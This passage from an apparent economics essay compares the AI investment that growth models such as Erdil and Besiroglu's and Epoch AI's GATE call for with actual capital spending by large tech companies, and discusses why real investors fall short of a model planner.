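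The objection is stronger if the people who own the machines want to spend. Trammell and Korinek note that Sachs and Kotlikoff, and several later papers, focus on the case where impatient retirees hold most of the capital. But Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income currently save a larger share of their income than people who live on wages. As machines take over the work, income would shift towards the group that saves more. Governments could change that by taxing the income from machines heavily and paying it out to people who spend it, so the saving rate would depend partly on politics.

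### How much people invest in AI now

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, 70% of investment goes to AI workers, which is 14% of output at a saving rate of 20%. World output is roughly $110 trillion, so the world would have to spend about $15 trillion a year on AI workers.

Actual spending is far lower. Zeoli estimates that the four largest buyers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, will invest $670 billion in 2026, while 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* gives a figure of about $750 billion. That is between 0.6% and 0.7% of world output, about a twentieth of what the model requires. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but other companies and governments invest in AI too. Even if total AI investment were twice these estimates, it would have to grow tenfold to meet the model's requirement.

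Capital spending by these companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and at that pace it would reach $15 trillion in about six years. They could not pay that much out of their present profits. 李 reports that Alphabet alone has borrowed about $85 billion in a year and plans to raise about $80 billion more by selling shares. AI that could do every job would earn far more than present systems do, which would make the money easier to raise.

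### What GATE finds when people choose how much to invest

*GATE* replaces the fixed saving rate with an imaginary planner, who divides world output between consumption, computing hardware, ordinary capital and research on chips and software to make people as well off as possible over time. Investment costs more when the capital stock grows quickly. For ordinary capital, the model's formula adds about 18% to the cost of investment when the stock grows by 30% a year, and the extra cost rises more steeply for computing hardware.

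In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the planner's best investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, compared with Erdil and Besiroglu's 14%. The planner invests this much before AI can do most jobs because bringing full automation forward is worth so much. The figure falls to about 15% if investors are unsure how far automation will go and developers capture only part of the benefit of their research.

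Growth in the default version reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It passes 30% a year once AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. If the two obstacles above apply and displaced workers cannot change jobs, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, but it still becomes explosive at around full automation.

These results are only partly relevant to growth without a research loop. GATE holds general technology constant, but it lets the economy pay for research that improves chips and software, so AI workers get cheaper as output grows. It also assumes that AI can replace people in every task without needing a robot body. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative description, not as precise predictions.

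The gap between $25 trillion and actual investment is the clearest sign that real investors do not behave like the planner. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubts about the cost of robots, and errors in the model, but say they cannot tell which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally be evidence that the planner's rule overstates how much people are willing to give up today for a much richer future. Most investors also doubt that AI will soon do every job, which is reason enough to invest far less than a planner who knows that it will. Their caution now is therefore weak evidence about how much they would invest once AI could do all the work.
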